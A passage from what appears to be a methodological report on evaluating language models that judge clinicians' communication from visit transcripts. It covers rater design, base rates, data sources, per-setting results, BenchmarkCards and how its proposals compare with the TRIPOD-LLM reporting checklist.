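| 10 | 1.9 | 732 | 74 |
| 23 | 3.2 | 1,232 | 54 |

Five to ten per provider looks like a sensible compromise, because recruiting a provider usually takes more effort than recording another of their visits.

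Sensitivity is much harder to measure when a behaviour is rare. If it is present in 0.5% of slices, slightly more often than provider irritation in the primary care recordings, finding 100 examples takes about 20,000 slices, or 1,000 hours of conversation. Even 100 examples would measure a sensitivity of 0.6 only to within about ten percentage points. Bedmutha and colleagues note that such examples often come from a few visits or providers. If five people supplied 20 examples each, the 100 examples would give about as much information as 34 independent ones, assuming an ICC of 0.1.

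If a judge model searches the recordings and people rate only what it flags, the benchmark will contain only the irritation that this model can recognise, so the model will appear to miss nothing. Rating a random sample of the unflagged slices would correct this in principle, but the sample might include very few of the cases the model missed. For example, if 100 of 20,000 slices contained irritation and the model flagged 80 of them, a sample of 2,000 unflagged slices would contain only about two of the other 20.

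### Real visits, actors and generated dialogue

Actors and language models can supply behaviours that real visits rarely contain, but each source has drawbacks.

| | Real visits | Actors playing patients | Model-generated dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Highest | Real provider, invented illness | Plausible text without a real encounter |
| Rare behaviours | Very few | Difficult patients on demand, but the provider may stay polite | As many as the builders want |
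| Privacy | Health details of real people | No real patient's details | Little risk, unless real cases supply the material |
| Consent | Patient, provider and anyone else present | Actor and provider | Only for any real source material |
| Effect of being recorded | People may hide irritation | Provider knows it is a test | None |

Only real visits can show how common a behaviour is and how often a model makes false flags in ordinary work, but they are also the hardest to obtain and share. The primary care recordings are not public, and other researchers have to ask about a data-use agreement. Permission to record a visit for a scribe's note should not count as permission to use it in a benchmark, and providers need a separate promise that their employer will not see the ratings. CHAI reports that some scribe companies never delete transcripts, but that audio is kept for at most about 90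 days and sometimes not at all, so the builders may have to arrange storage before the first visit.

Builders can reduce the effect of recording on how people behave, but they can't remove it. Where a scribe already records every visit, people may get used to it. If the builders choose visits at random afterwards, nobody can know in advance which appointments will be used and act differently in them.

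Actors are the obvious way to get more difficult conversations, and Bedmutha and colleagues are exploring this. An actor can play a patient who shouts or refuses treatment, but a provider who knows it is an exercise may stay calm. To get irritated providers, the builders would have to ask clinicians to act irritated. Acted irritation is probably easier to detect than real irritation, so a model's sensitivity to it is best treated as an upper limit on its sensitivity to real irritation.

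Generated dialogue has the same problem, but worse. If a model writes a scene in which "the doctor is irritated", another model may simply recognise the stereotype. K-Bench relies on generated patients. To their credit, Vowels and colleagues compared the generated patients' language with that of 50 real people talking to a chatbot, and found substantial overlap. However, the real conversations came from studies that did not let people at risk continue, so the comparison covers none of the suicidal or abused patients K-Bench was built for.

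A benchmark should probably use real visits to estimate false flag rates and base rates, actors for behaviours that are too rare in real visits, and generated dialogue only to check whether a model can handle obvious cases. The results from each source should be kept separate, because pooling them would produce a sensitivity that depends mostly on how much of the benchmark is acted.

Whatever the source, each speaker should have their own microphone. In one of Hallmen and André's collections, the separate audio channels were lost and software attributed 16.1% of the speech segments to the wrong person. Correcting these errors raised the correlation between transcript-based predictions and the expert's marks from 0.402 to 0.486.

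### Collect independent ratings and keep the disagreement

For a rare behaviour, one careful rater per slice isn't enough. Suppose a rater recognises every irritated provider but also wrongly marks irritation in 1% of the other slices. If irritation is present in 0.5% of slices, two thirds of this rater's "irritated" labels will be wrong. If three such raters work independently and the majority decides, about 6% will be wrong. The labels on the two irritated slices in the primary care benchmark are therefore doubtful too, because a single trained observer seems to have rated each slice.

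K-Bench's labelling procedure is worth copying. Six clinicians first practised on five transcripts and discussed their ratings with the researchers. At least three of them then independently rated each of 151 transcripts. The researchers used the most common answer as the reference label and settled ties by reviewing the transcript.

Without independent ratings, a low benchmark score can be hard to interpret. For *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026), 16 heart specialists wrote the questions and reference answers, and two senior colleagues reviewed them and resolved disagreements by discussion. The seven models averaged 17.34% on the multiple-choice ethics questions, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The models may be bad at ethics, the answer key may be wrong, or the questions may be ambiguous. Independent answers from several specialists would have helped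 to show which.

Researchers disagree about how many ratings each item needs. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating more documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, with a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could make comparisons between models more reproducible. The findings probably differ because the studies used different data and measures. A benchmark that only ranks models needs fewer ratings per item than one that shows where people disagree. For judging providers, a reasonable plan is three ratings for every slice and about ten for a random subset.

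The builders should publish the separate ratings with a code for each rater, so that analysts can account for raters' individual habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between a good model and a slightly worse one, using data in which 123 people had each rated the same 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored those habits and 0.045 when it accounted for them. In another collection, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, some measures needed five times as many ratings once the analysis took the batches into account. A strict rater affects every slice they rate, so the design effect applies to raters as well as providers.

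### Hold out whole providers and sites

Building or adjusting a judge model requires rated conversations, which must not come from the providers in the test. Otherwise the model can score well by learning a person's habits. Hallmen and André found an example of this with the actors in their vaccination consultations. When the same actor could appear in both the training and the test sessions, their full system, which also used voices and faces, had a correlation of 0.380 with the experts' marks. When they put all of an actor's sessions in the same set, it fell to 0.205. The version that used only transcripts barely changed (0.423 to 0.401), which suggests that the full system had partly learned to recognise the actors.

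Holding out whole sites is a harder test that shows whether a model works somewhere new. Hallmen and André did something similar by leaving out each of their three collections in turn: consultations about tick bites, consultations about vaccination, and meetings between teachers and parents. Surprisingly, their full system did better when they trained it on the other two collections (0.533) than when they trained it on the one it was tested on (0.420).

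This is the best evidence so far that judgements of communication can carry over from one kind of conversation to another. But all the conversations were simulations at one German university, and the rating forms had much in common. The system's scores also gave only a rough ranking of the sessions, not an accurate measure of how good each one was. Its average predictions ran only from 3.28 to 3.94 for sessions that experts marked from 2 to 5.

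Part of the test should stay secret. If companies can train on the conversations, scores may rise only because their models have memorized the answers. Bean and colleagues recommend a held-out set, and Vowels and colleagues withhold their prompts, transcripts and scoring examples. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the test, so an independent group should be able to inspect it. Secrecy also complicates testing the strongest commercial models, because the transcripts have to be sent to the companies that run them. The builders would need the patients' consent to send the transcripts and a contract that forbids the company to keep them.

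### Test irrelevant changes and compare with people

The builders can then run the perturbation tests described earlier, such as changing the provider's name. They should also run each model on two versions of every transcript, one straight from the speech recognition software and one that a person has corrected. The difference in error between the two versions shows how much comes from transcription. CHAI suggests making repairs when word error rates differ between groups by more than ten percentage points, although it describes its thresholds as reference points.

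Human raters have to be compared with the same reference as the model. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* proposes measuring a model's "rater equivalence", the number of people whose combined ratings would agree with a reference panel as well as the model's ratings do. K-Bench did not make this comparison. It uses an older model, GPT-4o, to score the chatbots' conversations. GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the model was more consistent than the clinicians.

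But a consensus is easier to match than one person. If every item had two possible answers and clinicians made independent mistakes, a pairwise agreement of 89.4% would mean that each clinician was right about 94.4% of the time. An equally accurate fourth clinician would then match the consensus of the other three on about 93.6% of items, so GPT-4o, at 94.2%, did about as well as one more clinician would. Its score may overstate its performance, since it covers all 151 transcripts, apparently including some that the researchers had used to adjust the prompt.

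### Report each setting separately

A model with a specificity of 0.97 in primary care and 0.83 in an emergency department has an average specificity of 0.90. This average makes the model look riskier than it is for family doctors and much safer than it is for emergency staff, who would get 17 false flags per hundred calm slices, compared with 3 in primary care. The average also depends on which settings the builders happened to include.

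CardioBench shows why a benchmark should report more than a single score. Average scores on its 13 tasks ranged from 17.25 for reading electrocardiograms to 86.38 for organising test reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall but sixth of seven on communication, safety and ethics. Scores also varied within a task depending on the measure. On communication with patients, a general rating of quality was 52.71 points higher than the share of required content that the answers covered, so the rating alone would not have shown how much the answers left out.

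CardioBench blends its two measures into one score for most tasks and ranks the models by an overall average. GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 62.55. The benchmark gives no confidence intervals for individual items and no results by patient group, and all its data come from one Shanghai hospital. A benchmark for judge models should publish misses and false flags for each behaviour in each setting, with confidence intervals that account for clustering. If the builders want to report a single score, the result from the worst setting is more useful than the average. A hospital that needs a single score can weight the results from each setting by its own mix of visits.

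### Whether anyone can afford it

The most obvious objection to this plan is that it takes too much work. For a behaviour present in about half of slices, such as warmth, a setting would need about 1,080 slices to yield the 539 without it. Rating each slice three times, at three minutes per rating, would take 162 hours of listening, or 810 hours for five settings. Pausing, replaying and filling in forms might double that to 1,620 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Recruitment is probably the bigger problem, since each setting needs 108 providers, or 540 altogether.

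The objection is right for rare behaviours, because three ratings of 20,000 slices take 3,000 hours of listening in a single setting. A benchmark should either test these behaviours with actors and label the results as coming from actors, or leave the behaviours out.

For common behaviours, a first version can be much smaller. Accepting a margin of 0.05 instead of 0.03 lowers the requirement to 39 providers and about 60 hours of listening per setting. Two settings would be enough to find out whether error rates differ substantially. Health systems that already use scribes have thousands of clinicians to recruit from. Several hospitals could share the cost, and testing each new model on the finished benchmark would be cheap.

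Skipping the benchmark also takes up providers' time. At the rate calculated earlier for the irritation judge, 100 providers who replayed all their false flags would together spend about 65 hours a day doing so. In 25 working days, that would reach the 1,620 hours that the five-setting benchmark needs.

Builders should be careful with providers' time. K-Bench's six clinicians each rated about 80 transcripts, on a form with up to 107 answers. A project meant to reduce providers' stress should not give them that much unpaid evening work. Trained coders can do most of the rating, but providers are needed to write the definitions and to rate a sample that shows whether the coders understand the setting. If three providers in each setting rated 100 slices, each would listen for five hours, in paid time that their employer sets aside. A hospital that can't spare that time can do without a judge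 model for appraisal, because it has no good way to check one.

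## What to report beside a benchmark score

Most hospitals will never build a benchmark, so they will have to decide whether a score somebody else published applies to their own staff. Specific facts about the data help them decide, such as that all the recordings in the primary care benchmark come from the West Coast of the United States, or that only 2 of its 508 slices contain an irritated provider. The head of an emergency department in Leeds can compare those facts with her own department and conclude that the score is almost no evidence about it. The usual warning that results may not generalise to other settings doesn't help her because it is true of every study.

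A useful limitation statement lets readers judge whether the model would make about as many mistakes in their setting as on the benchmark, and whether its labels would be useful there. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) proposes a way to organise such statements. Its main example is a chatbot for patients, but most of the method also applies to judge models.

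### Task and outcome assumptions

Raman and colleagues argue that healthcare models do worse in practice than on benchmarks mainly because of unstated assumptions about how people will use them. They use the term "task assumptions" for those that conversation data can test. For example, anyone who relies on a benchmark of doctor-written questions assumes that patients would ask in much the same way, and researchers can check this by collecting real patients' questions.

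An outcome assumption concerns what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether patients follow the model's advice. Researchers can't test it with conversations alone, however many they collect, so they have to observe what people do in a behavioural study or a randomised trial. One example in the paper is a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers had help from a language model. The workers rethought their tests and diagnoses and rated the notes made with the model's help more favourably, but they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

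The table below pairs the paper's four main assumptions with this report's equivalents for judge models.

| Chatbot for patients | Judge of providers | Type | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients write queries as doctors do | Local transcripts resemble the benchmark's | Task | Collect local transcripts |
| One message contains everything | A three-minute slice is enough to judge | Task | Have raters judge slices with and without the rest of the visit |
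| The model's answer is the decision | Providers and managers use the labels as intended | Outcome | Observe what they do with them |
| A convenient measure tracks better care | Agreement with coders tracks how patients feel | Outcome | Compare with patients' ratings, or run a trial |

The method defines a task assumption as one that researchers can test by comparing the prompts and responses in the benchmark with those in the place of use. For judge models, this comparison is not enough. It would miss the problem in the earlier "Lie still" example, where the words match and only the correct labels differ. A hospital therefore needs local experts' labels as well as local conversations. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories form a spectrum and that some assumptions require both kinds of data.

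### How 95% became 34%

The paper's worked example is a 2026 randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues of language models as medical assistants for the public. Given a complete description of a case in a single prompt, the models identified the condition 95% of the time. People who consulted the models in conversation identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. Accuracy in choosing what to do next, such as going to hospital or staying at home, fell much less, from 56% to 44%.

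Raman and colleagues divided the 61-point fall in diagnosis by removing one assumption at a time:

total gap = effect of who writes the queries + effect of multi-turn conversation + effect of outcome assumptions

61 = 12 + 19 + 30

Replacing the doctors' descriptions with patients' own, still in a single message, lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%. Moving from single messages to conversations of several turns lowered it to 64%. The researchers attributed the remaining fall, to 34%, to outcome assumptions, such as the assumption that the model's answer is the final decision when the user actually decides. They concluded that changes to the benchmark could have closed only about half of the gap between 95% and 34%.

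How much of the drop in accuracy is attributed to each step depends on the order of the steps, because the assumptions interact. Suppose the researchers had introduced multi-turn conversation first, with doctors still supplying the information. A doctor would mention the important symptoms unprompted, so accuracy might have fallen only to 90%. Conversation would then account for 5 points of the drop, and the later switch to patients for 26.

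The two task effects still add up to 31, and Raman and colleagues note that this total doesn't depend on their order. But it could change if the outcome assumptions were removed earlier. In the trial, users reached the right diagnosis about 53% as often as the models did in conversation (34 ÷ 64). If that ratio had also applied when the models had complete information, removing the outcome assumptions first would have lowered the score by 45 points.

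| Order of steps | Patient-written queries | Multi-turn conversation | Outcome assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 12 | 19 | 30 |
| Conversation first (invented) | 26 | 5 | 30 |
| Outcome assumptions first (calculated from the 53%) | 6 | 10 | 45 |

"About half" therefore describes the trial only roughly. The 30 points are also what was left over, so they include the effect of any other difference between the trial and the earlier tests. Raman and colleagues intend the method as a rough ranking, in which an assumption that has a large effect in several orders is worth testing first. Their broader point holds in every row of the table, since much of the failure appeared only once people had to use the answers.

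These numbers do not predict how far a judge model's score would fall, because a judge doesn't have to get a patient to describe symptoms. But a hospital could use the same method. It could start with the model's score on corrected benchmark transcripts, then test it on automatic transcripts, then on visits from its own clinics, and finally study what providers do with the labels.

### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

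A BenchmarkCard is a form on which a benchmark's designers state these assumptions. The version in the paper has six questions:

- What is the intended use?
- Who created the examples?
- Does each example contain all the necessary information?
- Is each example a single message or a conversation?
- Does the model's output count as the final decision?
- What outcome does the score measure?

The designers answer each question once, and anyone who wants to use a model then fills in a second column, stating whether each answer holds in their own setting. On the card for the diagnosis benchmark, the designers' column records that seven physicians created and reviewed the cases. The entry in the second column is "no" because patients would write their own queries. If every available benchmark gets a "no" on an important question, the hospital learns that no published score is a good guide.

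The older model cards describe one model, while a BenchmarkCard describes the test and remains valid when new models come out.

Reading the card is the first of five steps in what Raman and colleagues call staged evaluation, which they model on the phases of clinical trials. For a judge model, the steps might be:

1. Compare the card with the clinic where the hospital wants to use the model.
2. Collect local data on the task assumptions, such as transcripts with expert labels.
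3. Measure how much worse the model does on these data, and improve it where the drop is large.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by how much they matter and how little research supports them.
5. Test the most important ones on people, for example by giving half of the providers feedback and comparing the two groups' stress and their patients' ratings.

A hospital can sometimes avoid a test by changing its plans. For example, if it doesn't know how managers would use the labels, it can keep the labels from them.

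Raman and colleagues answer the objection that all this costs too much by saying that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples from the place of use. A few samples may be enough to reveal an obvious mismatch, such as an interpreter in half of the visits, but they are too few to reliably reveal subtler ones. Even if 30 local slices were all independent, the base rate of warmth would have to change by about 26 percentage points for a hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A test that small will find no difference between most pairs of clinics, and the hospital could mistake this for evidence that the score applies.

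A small gap between benchmark and practice makes a model safe to deploy only if the benchmark result was good enough. The paper omits this condition when it suggests that practitioners can safely deploy a model once the gap is small. The irritation judge described earlier was wrong in 27 of every 28 flags, and it would show no gap if it did equally badly in a new clinic.

Better models will not make the last two steps unnecessary, because somebody still has to find out whether their correct judgements help anyone.

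### A card for the primary care benchmark

The card below describes SocialLM, a study by Bedmutha and colleagues, but was written for this report. It adds questions about raters, base rates and missing information, which matter more when a model judges conversations than when it takes a medical quiz. The last column assumes a family practice in 2026 that wants to give its doctors private feedback based on transcripts.

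| Question | Type | Benchmark | Does it hold in the practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the intended use? | – | Tracking 20 social signals in primary care visits | Yes |
| Where do the recordings come from? | Task | A trial of a communication course on the US West Coast, 2002–2006; not public | Partly: similar visits, but 20 years later |
| Who took part? | Task | 22 providers who volunteered for the trial; 74 White and 17 non-White patients | Unknown for people unlike these |
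| What does the model receive? | Task | The transcript of one slice, about three minutes long | Yes, if the practice divides visits the same way |
| What is missing? | Task | Tone, pace, loudness, faces, gestures, and words that the Whisper software misheard | Partly: other software makes other mistakes |
| How common are the behaviours? | Task | Provider engaged in 78% of slices, warm in 49%, irritated in 0.4% | Unknown until somebody measures |
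| Who supplied the reference labels? | Both | Trained observers, apparently one per slice, without a formal guide | Unknown: local patients and experts may disagree |
| Does the model's label count as final? | Outcome | Yes | No: each doctor decides whether to believe it |
| What does the score measure? | Outcome | Agreement with the observers | No: the practice wants better conversations |
| Which models have researchers tested? | – | FLAN-T5-base, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | No: the practice would use a newer one |
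| Which uses does the evidence support? | – | Comparing models and prompts on common signals; studying which kinds of talk they misjudge | Shortlisting models, once somebody has tested current ones |
| Which uses does it not support? | – | Flagging irritation, measuring racial bias, appraising staff, judging visits in other settings or languages | Private feedback, until the practice has checked the labels on its own visits |

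The card includes a row on models because a buyer needs it. A card that strictly followed the original design would omit this row, because it describes the published scores and will change whenever somebody tests another model.

Staff appraisal is listed as an unsupported use because of the error rates, but Bedmutha and colleagues also warn that administrators could misuse such a system for surveillance. They report in their abstract that performance varies with the patient's race and the part of the visit, but omit that the comparison by race included only 17 non-White patients.

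### A minimum list for judges of communication

The card describes the test, but the results also need explanation. This report proposes six items to publish with any score for a model that judges provider communication.

1. False flags and misses per 100 conversations, at a realistic base rate. Providers experience individual flags and never see a balanced accuracy. At the rates in the primary care benchmark, the irritation judge would produce about 59 false flags and 2 true ones per 100 visits. Publishing the count for a second base rate helps readers whose clinics differ. If irritation were present in 5% of slices, the same model would produce about 56 false flags and at most 28 true ones.

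2. Results for each setting and group, with confidence intervals and the number of providers. A single figure can hide large differences. Across 13 studies in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, most of which tested judges of AI output, agreement with experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96. It was 0.89 for checking facts in accounts of hospital stays and 0.73 for rating mental health counselling. Where a group has only a few examples of a behaviour, authors should print the count instead of a percentage.

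3. How well the human raters agreed, and how their ratings became the reference label. In one study from the same review, a model agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching any one expert is a very lenient test. If three experts answered yes or no at random, a coin toss would match at least one of them 87.5% of the time. The statistic matters too, since another study had a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data.

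4. The transcription error rate for each group of speakers, including how often the software attributed speech to the wrong person. Without it, a hospital can't tell whether its own transcripts are good enough for the score to apply. A model can do well on clean material and badly on altered material. When researchers altered the medical concepts that Claude Opus 4.6 was checking, its kappa with human annotators fell from 0.78 to 0.24. That was a different task, and speech recognition makes different changes, but the drop is a reason to test on realistic transcripts.

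5. The exact model version, the full prompt, the settings and the date of the test. Companies update and withdraw models, so a score may belong to a system that a hospital can no longer buy. The prompt can change how strict a judge is. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* mentions an examiner model in medical education that marked leniently until its instructions told it to be stricter.

6. The effects on providers that nobody has measured. For the primary care benchmark, the statement could read: "No study has tested whether these labels change how providers talk, how stressed they are or how their patients feel." Otherwise, readers may assume that an accurate model is also a helpful one.

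### How the list compares with TRIPOD-LLM

Medical journals already use checklists of what authors should report. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends an older checklist for prediction models to cover language models. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of the subitems, 32 apply to every study, and the others depend on the study's design and task.

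Gallifant and colleagues call the checklist a living document and planned for an expert panel to discuss updates every three months. As of December 2026, no later version appears to have been published. A 2026 journal article includes a completed checklist, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, with the same 19 items. Any revision should appear first on the project's website, so authors should check there before relying on the 2025 article.

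| Proposed item | Closest TRIPOD-LLM items | What authors could still leave out |
|---|---|---|
| False flags and misses | Numbers with and without the label (16a); relevance of the measures to real use (7b) | The number of each kind of error |
| Results by setting and group | Characteristics of the data from each setting (16b); fairness and uncertainty (19a, 19b) | Separate results with intervals |
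| Human agreement | Raters' background, instructions and agreement (7d, 8a–8c) | How disagreeing ratings became one label |
| Transcription error | Processing and quality checks, and whether they were similar across groups (5d) | The error rate |
| Model version and prompt | Version, settings, date of use and prompt design (6a, 6c, 7c, 9a, 9b) | The full wording of the prompt |
| Effects on providers | Limitations and intended use (19b, 19d) | That nobody measured them |

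TRIPOD-LLM covers human raters more thoroughly than the proposed list does. For example, authors have to report what proportion of the data more than one person labelled. It is weakest on errors. Under item 7a, authors report the presence and type of errors for tasks such as answering questions and summarising text, but not for classification, which is what a judge does when it answers yes or no. Authors could therefore complete the checklist without reporting any false flags. In the form attached to the 2026 article, item 7a does not mention errors.

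Gallifant and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for appraising quality. The answers on the 2026 form, for example, are page numbers or "N/A", so a reader can use them to find where the article describes the raters, but not to judge whether there were enough of them.

TRIPOD-LLM also assumes that models work only with text. For judges that listen to audio, Gallifant and colleagues suggest following the guideline anyway and using common sense about what to add, which should include details of the recording. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines, also lists TRIPOD-Cluster, a 2023 checklist for prediction models developed or tested on clustered data. It could help authors whose slices come from a few providers.

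The proposed list works best as a supplement to the longer TRIPOD-LLM checklist. An author who has completed TRIPOD-LLM will already have most of the material needed for the proposed list.

### If people quote only the score

People may quote scores and ignore the limitations, however well authors describe them. This worry is reasonable because many readers never get past the abstract, and TRIPOD-LLM's 12-item checklist for abstracts does not explicitly require limitations. The closest item covers "broader implications or concerns". Nobody appears to have measured how often people quote medical benchmark scores without the limitations, or whether cards would help. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that they have proposed BenchmarkCards but not validated them.

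One remedy is to print the number of correct flags next to the score wherever the score appears. "Balanced accuracy for irritation: 0.947" looks like a recommendation, but adding five words, "(2 of 56 flags correct)", corrects that impression. A salesperson could still delete the bracket, so the safer option is to make the count the headline result and put the balanced accuracy in an appendix.

Error counts can also be manipulated, since a company could make its flags look more accurate by assuming that irritation is common. Anyone who reports these counts therefore has to take the base rate from real visits and say which visits they used.

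Another remedy is to make cards compulsory. Raman and colleagues suggest that conferences require a card with each benchmark submission, and that sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and data, include one with each benchmark. Gallifant and colleagues want journals to enforce their checklist and funders to ask for a reporting plan. Such rules would get the forms written, but authors can satisfy them with vague answers that nobody reads.

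A purchasing rule would probably have more effect, because a company that wants a contract has a reason to answer follow-up questions. Before signing, a hospital could demand the card and the six items, then check the error rates on its own visits. The company should not fill in the column about whether the assumptions hold locally, because it wants the sale and could too easily answer "partly". Providers or their union should help fill it in, because the false flags will affect them.

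Raman and colleagues also consider the objection that cards only record what practitioners already know. They reply that practitioners have very different backgrounds, and that someone can know a benchmark differs from practice without knowing how much the difference matters. The same applies to judge models. Any doctor knows that a transcript leaves out tone of voice, but few could guess how many of the flags a judge model raises from transcripts are wrong.

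The hospital could attach that information to every flag in a sentence such as "About 1 in 28 flags of this kind is correct", so doctors would not need to read a card. The figure should be the precision measured in the hospital's own clinics. If the hospital would be embarrassed to tell doctors that figure, it should not send the flag.
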